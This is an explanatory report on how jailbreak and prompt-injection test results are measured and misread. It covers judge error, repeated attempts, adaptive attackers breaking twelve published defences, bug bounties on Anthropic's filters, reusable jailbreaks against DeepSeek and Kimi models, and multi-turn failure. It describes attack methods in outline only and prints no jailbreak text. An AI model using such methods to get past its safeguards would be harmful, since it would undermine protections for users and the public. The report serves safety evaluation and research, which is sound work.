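A rerun of the experiment measured how much the sampling settings mattered. One of these settings, temperature, controls how randomly each word is chosen. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, whereas the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures the attack became less likely to succeed on many requests, but more requests had at least a small chance of producing a success. A 5% chance per attempt becomes a 92% chance of at least one success in 49 attempts. Most of the apparent effect of the sampling settings came from combining them with repeated attempts.

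Repetition can rival a purpose-built jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per request but trying the plain, unaltered requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new jailbreak clearly ought to beat simple repetition before anyone calls it an advance. These were open models from 2023, and the percentages don't apply to current assistants.

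Failure rates are also hard to compare across types of harm. If a model fails more often on requests about adult content than on requests about hate speech, the reason may be that the adult-content requests were easier to answer. The comparison makes sense if both sets reflect what users ask.

A measurement can be invalid because of the requests themselves. Chu and colleagues' list of harmful requests included questions about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which no developer's policy forbids answering. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the list's ten requests about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy at the time, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly harmless. Many asked only whether the model could do something. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence about a model's safety.

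It can also fail because of the judge. Let a be the true success rate, T the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and F the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. For single attempts, the measured rate will on average be:

T × a + F × (1 − a)

Suppose that half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and that the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. On the first system, the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The first system looks 14 points worse only because more of the judge's mistakes on it are failed attacks counted as successes.

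False alarms matter most when harm is rare. If 1% of responses are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones will flag about 2.9% of all responses, and more than two-thirds of the responses counted as successful attacks will be harmless.

### How much the judge changes the result

Researchers often leave the definition of harm to the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave none, 23 borrowed one from earlier work, and 18 left it to the model used as judge (some papers did more than one of these).

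They then tested what difference the judge makes when the responses stay the same. They ran two attacks on two old open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, using all 520 requests in AdvBench. They gave the 2,080 responses to eight automated judges from the literature, ranging from a list of refusal phrases to GPT-4o with written criteria. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 responses to the weaker attack, GCG, by hand.

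GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, according to the hand labels. The eight automated judges gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Of the 1,040 responses, all eight judges labeled 918 as failures and 10 as successes. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes the human labeler found. When successes are this rare, a judge can label nearly every response correctly and still get the success rate badly wrong.

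Llama 3 appeared safer than Llama 2 under one automated judge and less safe under another. The classifier from HarmBench, a public test suite, put the attack success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier had missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation, and the moderation tool had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. Only the moderation tool's difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the human labels showed no clear difference between the models.

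The success rate also depends on the cutoff score. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only the maximum score, as some papers do, gave 1.3%. Another judge's scores clustered at the two ends of its scale, so its success rate hardly changed with the cutoff.

Some of these differences are errors, and others reflect real disagreement about harm. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates, which some judges flagged for violence and others treated as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model complied from whether the result could hurt anyone. Their rule counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm, but for requests about weapons or hacking it counted any steps towards the goal, even steps that wouldn't work. Another team could reasonably choose a different rule, and a single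 annotator's labels are a reference point rather than the truth.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse performance from judges. The study collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and changing the cutoff didn't help. But the humans labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore describes hard cases, much like the 112 responses on which Wan and colleagues' judges disagreed.

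Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, independently each time, an attacker who makes 392 attempts per request will appear to succeed on 32% of requests to a model that never produces anything harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that humans had confirmed as harmful. This correction is crude because it can only lower a rate and ignores any harm the judge missed. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

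Adding more judges is a weaker remedy. On several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong according to the human labels. The unanimous verdicts in the ADVERSA pilot are encouraging, but someone would therefore have to read the four replies to confirm them.

### Missing numerators and denominators

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 gives a precise-looking figure but leaves out the rate that matters, which is how often the model's responses were harmful. Kaur recounts that Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts, and that on four of them it gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed example of a refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful.

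If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the number of harmful responses could be from 4 to 20, which would put the rate per response between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card reports that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, but this isn't enough to calculate the total. The rate per response would be closer to what users experience, but the rate per prompt is still useful for estimating how many requests an attacker could break with five attempts.

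In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the documents reported how strongly outcomes for related prompts were correlated. Kaur asks developers to publish the number of trials, the number of harmful results in the same unit, and the number of responses per prompt. Developers already have these figures when they finish a test, so publishing them would take almost no extra work.

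### Following one system over time

A developer who only wants to know whether this month's version is better than last month's may not need the true success rate. The developer can answer that question with an imperfect score if the procedure stays the same and T and F are the same for both versions. Under the formula for judge error, the measured change then equals the true change multiplied by (T − F). With T at 0.9 and F at 0.3, a true fall of ten percentage points shows up on average as a fall of six, which understates the improvement but has the right direction.

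However, T and F may change with the model. A new version might replace flat refusals with long, cautious answers that the judge misreads. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for harm, though they rarely made this mistake with other models. Developers can check for such a change by having people label a sample of flagged and unflagged responses from each version. They also need to keep the judge, its cutoff, the sampling settings and the number of attempts the same across versions.

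The test prompts must also stay out of training. If engineers train the new version on last month's successful attacks, its score on those attacks will improve even if it is no better at resisting others. Large changes in score are safer to interpret than small ones. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, an attack that altered the model itself was far more successful than GCG by all eight judges' scores, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge.

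Two results can sometimes be compared even when the tests used different procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a system used in Canada, which needs different tests in English and French. The results can be comparable if both tests apply the same definition of harm and each measures it well in its own language.

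## Experiments with fixed prompts, adaptive attackers and long expert campaigns

A static test set is a list of attack prompts that testers reuse unchanged on every system, so a developer can use it to compare two versions of an assistant. Attackers, however, drop prompts that stop working and write new ones. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes the attack in response to the system's answers. Several research teams have tested the same systems with both static test sets and adaptive attackers, and the results often differ enormously.

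### Twelve defences that had passed their own tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually on a fixed test set or against an attack program that wasn't adapted to the defence.

Three of the defences change the prompt, for example by marking the text that the model should trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Three more train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, separate models that look for signs of an attack. The other two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel, for example, checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading a suspicious document.

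Every attacker repeatedly proposed prompts, scored how close each one came to succeeding, kept the best and wrote new ones based on them. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording would make the harmful answer more likely. Reinforcement learning trains a second model to attack by rewarding prompts that come close. In these experiments, it ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. A search program keeps a pool of promising prompts and has a language model write variations on them, for up to 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, who could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

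The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to interrupt harmful answers, and on 98% against RPO, an optimised protective prompt. MetaSecAlign is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks, but the search program reached 96%.

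The table shows more of the AgentDojo results. The first number in each cell is the success rate of AgentDojo's own fixed attack, and the second is the search program's success rate.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 5% / 96% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 1% / 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 4% / 99% |
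| Protect AI (filter) | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% | 6% / 94% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% | 4% / 95% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% | 4% / 82% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 0% / 64% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 84% |

Nasr and colleagues summarize their results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as attack success rates as low as 1% for static attacks and above 95% for adaptive ones. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model that already had special training. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack got past Spotlighting 28% of the time. The search program succeeded 99% of the time on both models, so the large difference in static rates did not predict any difference in resistance to an adaptive attacker.

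The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so a static test could not have shown whether any of the defences helped. The search program succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise these rates too, but they did not test this.

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but some of that resistance may come from blocking too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search program succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when it had no information about the defence, and 95% when the researchers gave it a description of how the defence worked.

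Nasr and colleagues report that the contest produced successful attacks on every challenge, although their tables list a success rate of 0.0% for a few combinations of model and defence. Rounding or the contest's stricter rule that the assistant also had to finish the user's own task might explain this. The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor guide to a defence's strength. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions beat PromptGuard, but only 9.3% succeeded with no defence. PromptGuard probably didn't make the model weaker. Contestants earned more points for shorter attacks, so many kept submitting after finding one that worked.

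Nasr and colleagues tested the defences on different benchmarks, so an attack success rate of 98% against one and 90% against another does not mean that the first is weaker. They gave the attackers a lot of help, including the filters' confidence scores and as much computing power as they needed. This is normal in computer security, where a defence should survive an opponent who knows how it works, but the results overstate what a casual attacker could do. Most of the targets were single defences around a model, without the account bans and human investigators that protect a commercial product. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

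Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that make an assistant commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because an injected instruction can't change that plan and the attack would fail in most of their scenarios. They note that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks. Still, the 12 failures are evidence about defences based on prompts, training and filters, and they don't show that every design would fail.

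### What passing a known list shows

Attacks on public lists are usually there because they worked on an earlier model. Developers read the same lists, and many train their models or filters on those attacks or close variants. A good score may then show only that the system has learned the list. RPO's wording, for example, was tuned against existing attacks, and it failed when Nasr and colleagues generated new ones. Image-recognition researchers had found the same problem years earlier. Training on a fixed set of doctored images gave little protection against new ones, but generating new attacks throughout training did help.

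Blocking the attacks on a list is weak evidence that a model is safe if almost every new model, safe or unsafe, blocks them. A longer list doesn't help if the extra prompts are equally familiar.

Failing a known list is much more informative. FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, found an example in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct harmful request. FAR.AI then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Any static test set that included this jailbreak would have revealed the flaw.

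The testers developed two attacks themselves, in about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded on 99.6% of requests. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

FAR.AI found the same pattern six months later in Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they reused one short attack on every request, it complied with 99.4% in the most successful test. They got harmful help in every category they tried.

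The 0.3% figure measures what happens when someone asks openly and makes no effort to get around a refusal. A developer could use it to learn how the model responds to naive users. It doesn't measure resistance to attack, so a safety report that gave only this number would badly mislead its readers.

The attack on Kimi was a fixed piece of text. Somebody had to find it by trial and error, but anyone could then use it on new requests without adapting it. A developer can add such a text to its test set and block it, so the next attacker has to search again. This doesn't work for copies of a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't update them.

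### People and programs as attackers

In 2024, expert testers could do far better than attack programs. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, for at most 30 minutes each. Other people and a model checked their successes.

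The testers' success rate exceeded 70% against defences that had shown single-digit rates in automated single-turn tests. On the three defences where Li and colleagues also ran six attack programs, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six programs combined. A successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average.

CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, a defence that uses the Circuit Breakers method, but human testers broke CYGNET more often. A developer who chose between the two defences on their automated scores would therefore have picked the one that was weaker against people.

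These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and are several generations old. The comparison was also uneven, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The human testers could hold a conversation, while the programs had only one message, and about 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench used more than one turn. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the testers' advantage came from being human and how much came from having more turns.

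Programs have since matched people against some of the same defences. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack succeeded on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers, a defence that once took skilled people to break. The older programs were also very inefficient. GCG, a baseline in several of the studies, needs about 256,000 queries to produce one short string of text.

A larger set of data comes from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking language models by solving puzzles, most of which involve extracting hidden text. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. Users solved a puzzle 69.5% of the time when they used any automation on it, and 47.6% of the time when they worked entirely by hand.

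These rates cover all of a user's attempts at one puzzle. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. One program succeeded on its 614th attempt. The larger number of attempts probably explains much of the difference in success rates.

Some of the gap may also come from who chose to automate. People who can write an attack program are likely to be more skilled and committed than the many casual visitors in the manual group. The researchers also had to guess from timing and volume which sessions were automated. They labelled every session with ten or fewer requests as manual, which put anyone who tried a puzzle briefly and left into the manual group.

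People who solved a puzzle by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. Mulla and colleagues point out that this comparison is also biased, because people don't write a program for a puzzle that takes two minutes. Pure automation had a higher success rate (76.9%) than a mixture of manual and automated sessions (63.1%). Users may have turned to a mixture when their first approach was failing, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily count against the paper's advice to combine the two.

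Nasr and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search program had attacked. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. But hundreds of people took part, and the program had only one run per scenario. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. These results support the claim that a large and varied crowd finds attacks that one program misses, but they are much weaker evidence that a typical expert does.

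People have an advantage over automated attackers when nobody can define a good measure of progress. The Crucible puzzles confirm a success immediately, so a program can keep trying until it gets one. No such check exists for a dangerous answer about biology, and a program may learn to satisfy the scoring rule without getting a dangerous answer. Nasr and colleagues saw this problem when their attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

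Programs are better than people at trying thousands of variations, repeating the same procedure on each new version and running overnight at low cost. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends using them alongside people, mainly because manual work is slow and expensive. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion out of concern for the testers, and warns that automation could erode the human expertise that the work depends on. Neither recommendation is based on a direct comparison of people and programs, but both are consistent with the results from Crucible and the contest.

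The balance may also have changed since 2025, as the models that write the attacks have become much more capable. OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, while four outside organisations, which also used human experts, found none that met OpenAI's criteria. These results show that a developer would be unwise to rely on people alone, though they don't settle which effort was better, because the two had different budgets and goals.

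### The record of Constitutional Classifiers

If a fixed list of prompts is too easy to pass, developers can pay skilled people to attack a system for as long as they like and record how long it withstands them. Anthropic has published one of the most detailed records of such a test, for a set of defensive filters called Constitutional Classifiers. The company trained them on artificial conversations that a model generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content.

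Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes testing that began with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

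Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing power and refused far fewer harmless requests. It first tested this version on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, and 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% for the same model without the filters. In February 2025, the company invited the public to spend a week trying to get the new version to answer eight questions about chemical weapons.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants passed them all on the sixth and seventh days, and one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's method borderline and the other two not universal. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

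The prototype that survived 3,000 hours of testing and the public version that later broke were different systems, and their participants faced different questions and rules. The results are also closer than they look. Anthropic estimates that the public trial involved about 3,700 hours of work by people who passed at least one level. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour test would find none 44% of the time. The prototype may have been stronger, but the absence of a universal jailbreak in its test is weak evidence that it was.

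Anthropic's figure of 3,700 hours covers only the 339 people who passed at least one level. Counting everyone who tried the system gives 13,960 people and more than 10,000 hours. Most of the additional people were probably curious visitors, so leaving them out is reasonable, but it reduces the reported time to a universal jailbreak by almost two thirds.

The figures also show that many attacks can succeed while a defence officially holds. Each of those 339 people got at least one answer that the automated judge considered detailed enough to be harmful. In Anthropic's threat model, the main danger is a method that works on every question, because a weapon maker would need help with many steps. Under a threat model in which one answer could be enough, the system failed hundreds of times that week.

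The judge also made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% for one question. Anthropic found that rerunning the judge would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and regraded the work of two people who had passed seven levels. These errors were too rare to change the main result.

In May 2025, Anthropic moved its participants to an invitation-only bounty on the filters for Claude Opus 4, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The company also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people found on social media and public forums. This brings in attacks from people who never joined a test, but only those that someone notices and reports.

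Further testing showed that the first filters were still vulnerable to two broad types of attack, partly because they checked the user's messages and the model's replies separately. Anthropic replaced them with a filter that checks both together, which more than halved successful attacks by human testers. The final version adds a low-compute first check of the model's internal activity. In a month of real traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

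Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts on this system. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) also thanks the UK and US government testing bodies and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system.

The absence of a universal jailbreak adds little evidence. If the new system had been exactly as weak as the one in the public trial, and the testers equally good, they would still have found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities is better evidence, because Anthropic measured it for several designs and this one had the lowest rate, although that rate is based on a single discovery.

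### Expert time and money as measures of strength

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. It measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that they succeeded against every system tested, but that breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. Davies gives the two times as 10 minutes and 7 hours in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work.

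The increase is large, but comparing the time to a first jailbreak on two models can't measure it precisely. If AISI found one jailbreak for each model, and jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant rate, the true ratio could be from just above 1 to about 1,600, with 95% confidence. More jailbreaks per model would narrow this range. The experts also gain experience between models, which would make the newer model look weaker than it is. The evidence for an increase is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was 40-fold.

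The time needed to break an assistant's safeguards also varies with the type of harm. Davies reports that in one comparison it took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put most of their effort into a few catastrophic risks, and a single figure for a whole assistant would hide this. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so developers can't expect safeguards to improve just because models do.

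*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measures an attacker's effort by the money needed to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a category. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, built a program that recombines them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They then estimated how much an attacker using the same program would have to spend.

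Breaking Grok 4.5 across all the categories cost $58, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The program found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It adds that this is "not a certificate of safety". These figures are for an attacker who does little more than run the program. For some models, an expert who learned from the results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

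The leaderboard tested every model with the same program under the same conditions, so its results can be compared in ways that most developers' reports can't. A difference between $58 and $14,000 is too large to be due to chance. But the $14,000 figure depends on the set of components, and one new idea could quickly make it obsolete. Someone had already found a way past Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch.

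### What "held for 3,000 hours" supports

Whether a system withstands 3,000 hours of attacks depends partly on the attackers' skills, tools, access and reasons to keep going. In Anthropic's first bounty, 183 people spent an average of about 16 hours each. This is very different from one expert working full time for a year and a half, since most of the group will spend their first hours trying the same obvious ideas.

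Each person's effort is better treated as one campaign, since later attempts build on earlier ones. If the 183 participants were independent and equally skilled, their failure to find a universal jailbreak would put the upper limit on each one's chance of success at about 1.6%. In the public trial, one entry out of 339 succeeded, or 0.3%. Even at that rate, if 1,000 similar people tried, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time.

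Constant rates are only a rough guide here, because attackers learn. All four of the people or teams who passed every level of the public trial did so in its last two days. This could be chance or the result of cash prizes that Anthropic announced on the third day, but it could also be because people needed several days to understand the filters. If so, results from the first five days would not reliably predict what would have happened in the next five.

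The size of the prize also affects the result. One top prize of $15,000 spread over 3,000 hours works out at $5 an hour. Some experts may take part for the challenge or the recognition, but a skilled consultant can find better-paid work, and a criminal or a government might value a working jailbreak far more than the prize. An unclaimed bounty shows that finding the flaw took more work than the people it attracted were willing to do.

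Test conditions can make an attacker's work easier or harder than it would be in practice. Anthropic's public trial told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real weapon maker might have to carry out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout. In a live product, it could have investigated users who kept triggering the filters, closed their accounts or updated the defence. Both differences suggest that the same people would have needed longer to misuse the real product. On the other hand, they knew their attempts were welcome, and the trial ended after seven days.

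How long a model withstands attack can still be useful evidence. If the same team needs minutes to break one model and hours to break the next, the second probably takes more effort to attack, and some attackers will give up or choose an easier target. A slower attack also gives a developer more time to notice a suspicious account. These benefits depend on the threat model, since seven hours of work may deter a curious teenager but would hardly hinder a well-funded group.

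The effort of finding a jailbreak also falls only on whoever finds it first. The universal jailbreak in Anthropic's trial took thousands of collective hours to find, but malicious finders could have shared it in minutes. The old DeepSeek jailbreak took FAR.AI about 15 minutes because someone else had already found it. The hours to a first break therefore estimate how long a jailbreak might go undiscovered under a given amount of attack. Estimating the resulting harm also requires knowing how quickly the method would spread and how soon the developer could block it.

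## Why a system can hold for many turns and then fail

An assistant whose risk of giving a harmful reply is the same on every turn will still fail late in some long conversations. People tend to assume that a late failure happened because something earlier in the conversation made the assistant more likely to fail, but this is only sometimes the cause.

### Late failures without any decline

A turn is one message from the user together with the assistant's reply. The hazard is the probability that the assistant fails at a given turn if it has not failed before. If the hazard is a constant h, the probability of getting through T turns without a failure is (1 − h)^T. At a hazard of 1% per turn, 90% of ten-turn conversations finish without a failure, but only 37% of hundred-turn conversations do. The assistant is no weaker at turn 100 than at turn 1, but a longer conversation gives it more chances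 to fail.

If a developer runs twenty ten-turn tests on this assistant, all twenty will be clean about 13% of the time. The developer could then apply the rule of three to the 200 clean turns and get an upper limit of about 1.5% per turn on the hazard. At that rate, only 22% of hundred-turn conversations would be clean.

### Telling a constant hazard from a rising one

Suppose a second assistant also has a hazard of 1% for the first ten turns, but its hazard then rises by 0.1 percentage points every turn until it reaches 10% at turn 100. A survival curve shows the share of conversations that are still clean after each turn. The table gives both assistants' curves at four points.

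| After turn | Clean conversations, constant hazard | Clean conversations, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 25 | 78% | 69% |
| 50 | 61% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.5% |

A test that stops at turn 10 can't distinguish these assistants, however many conversations it includes. For most conversations, it records only that no failure occurred before the test ended. Statisticians call such observations right-censored. Treating these conversations as ones that would never fail overstates the system's safety, and discarding them understates it. The usual method divides the failures at each turn by the number of conversations still running, then multiplies the resulting survival rates together, so a censored conversation counts for as long as it lasted. The method can't estimate the hazard at turns that no conversation reached.

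In this example, longer conversations would quickly show whether the hazard is constant or rising. If a developer ran ten conversations until each one failed or reached turn 100, the chance of at least one reaching turn 100 without failing would be 99% with the constant hazard and 5% with the rising one. A gentler rise would take more conversations to detect. Conversations that end without a failure must also end for reasons unrelated to their risk. If testers give up on conversations that seem unlikely to produce a failure, or users leave when the replies become disturbing, the remaining conversations are a biased sample.

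The hazard can also appear to fall, as it did in the ADVERSA pilot, where three of the 15 conversations failed on the first turn, one failed on the second, and the other 11 reached the ten-turn limit. This doesn't necessarily mean the assistants became more careful, because conversations with easier objectives tend to fail first, leaving the harder ones. If each conversation has a constant hazard, the average will always stay flat or fall. A mix of easy and hard objectives therefore can't create a rise by itself, though it can hide a real one within individual conversations.

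A rising average is therefore good evidence that something changes during the conversation, though the change may be in the user's messages. Many attackers build up to a harmful request slowly, so a failure at turn 12 may mean only that the request came then. A more informative experiment would keep the final request fixed and randomly vary how many turns come before it and what they contain. For example, comparing harmless padding with earlier concessions would separate the effects of length and content.

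### Earlier replies that stay in the conversation

Researchers have proposed several reasons why an assistant might become more likely to fail on each turn as a conversation continues. Experiments directly support two of them, the influence of earlier text in the conversation and drift away from the assistant's trained character, though mostly in small or open models. Experiments also show that models fail to correct early wrong assumptions and that attackers benefit from feedback, but these findings don't by themselves show that either effect makes ordinary long conversations more dangerous. Instructions losing their influence as the conversation gets longer, stored memories, and the influence of other agents are also plausible causes, but the evidence for them is more indirect.

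Each reply from a language model depends on the whole conversation so far, including the model's own previous replies. If the assistant has already helped with part of a harmful request, the conversation contains an example of it helping, and helping again is a natural continuation.

Some evidence for this comes from *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), which analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from 3,278 real conversations in a Stanford collection. The odds that the next reply would be undesirable were 4.7 times as high when a higher share of the earlier conversation was undesirable, and 2.7 times as high when the user's message immediately beforehand was undesirable. The length of the conversation made almost no difference (1.04 times).

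Johnson and Huo think this pattern rules out explanations based on length, on recent messages alone or on persistent topics. Persistent topics are hard to rule out, because a user who keeps returning to the same delusion could prompt undesirable replies early and late in a conversation, even if the early replies had no effect on the later ones. The conversations also came from only 19 people, all of whom had suffered harm, so they can't show how often typical conversations go wrong.

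### What Wolf and colleagues proved

A theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) explains how steadily accumulating text could cause a sudden failure. The paper treats a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The badly behaved source has a weight α before anyone types anything. Each sentence that is more typical of that source than of the other increases its weight, according to Bayes' rule.

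Suppose the bad source starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is 20 times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. After three sentences, the weight of the bad source is only 0.8%. After four it is 14%, and after five it is 76%. The evidence builds up at a constant rate, but an observer who sees only the replies would see a model that holds for several sentences and then fails.

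People often summarise the theorem as saying that a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour with a non-zero probability. The actual conditions are stricter. The bad source must behave badly on average after every possible prompt. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1 and require the bad source's average to be at or below some negative number γ. The two sources must also remain distinguishable. However much text the bad source has already produced, its next sentence must favour the bad source over the good one by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. (In the example above, β is about 3.) If these conditions hold, then for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

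(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the bad source much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. When β is 3, making it a thousand times rarer adds between two and three sentences. Generating a thousand replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds the same small number of sentences.

To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023, in place of the bad source, after fine-tuning it to behave badly. They sampled prompts from this copy and gave them to the original model, which began to behave badly after roughly three sentences. A protective instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence. The behaviours were traits such as expressing anti-immigration views, so the experiment did not test whether the model would give competent help with something dangerous.

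Attackers can't sample from the bad source inside a commercial model, although the experiment suggests that an imitation of it may be good enough. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, so a model could agree to help with a weapon and then write useless instructions. The theorem doesn't cover filters or account bans. The paper's conclusion that an adversarial prompt can undo any realistic alignment of a model whose weights stay fixed depends on the assumption that real models contain a bad source of this kind, which the paper leaves for future work to investigate.

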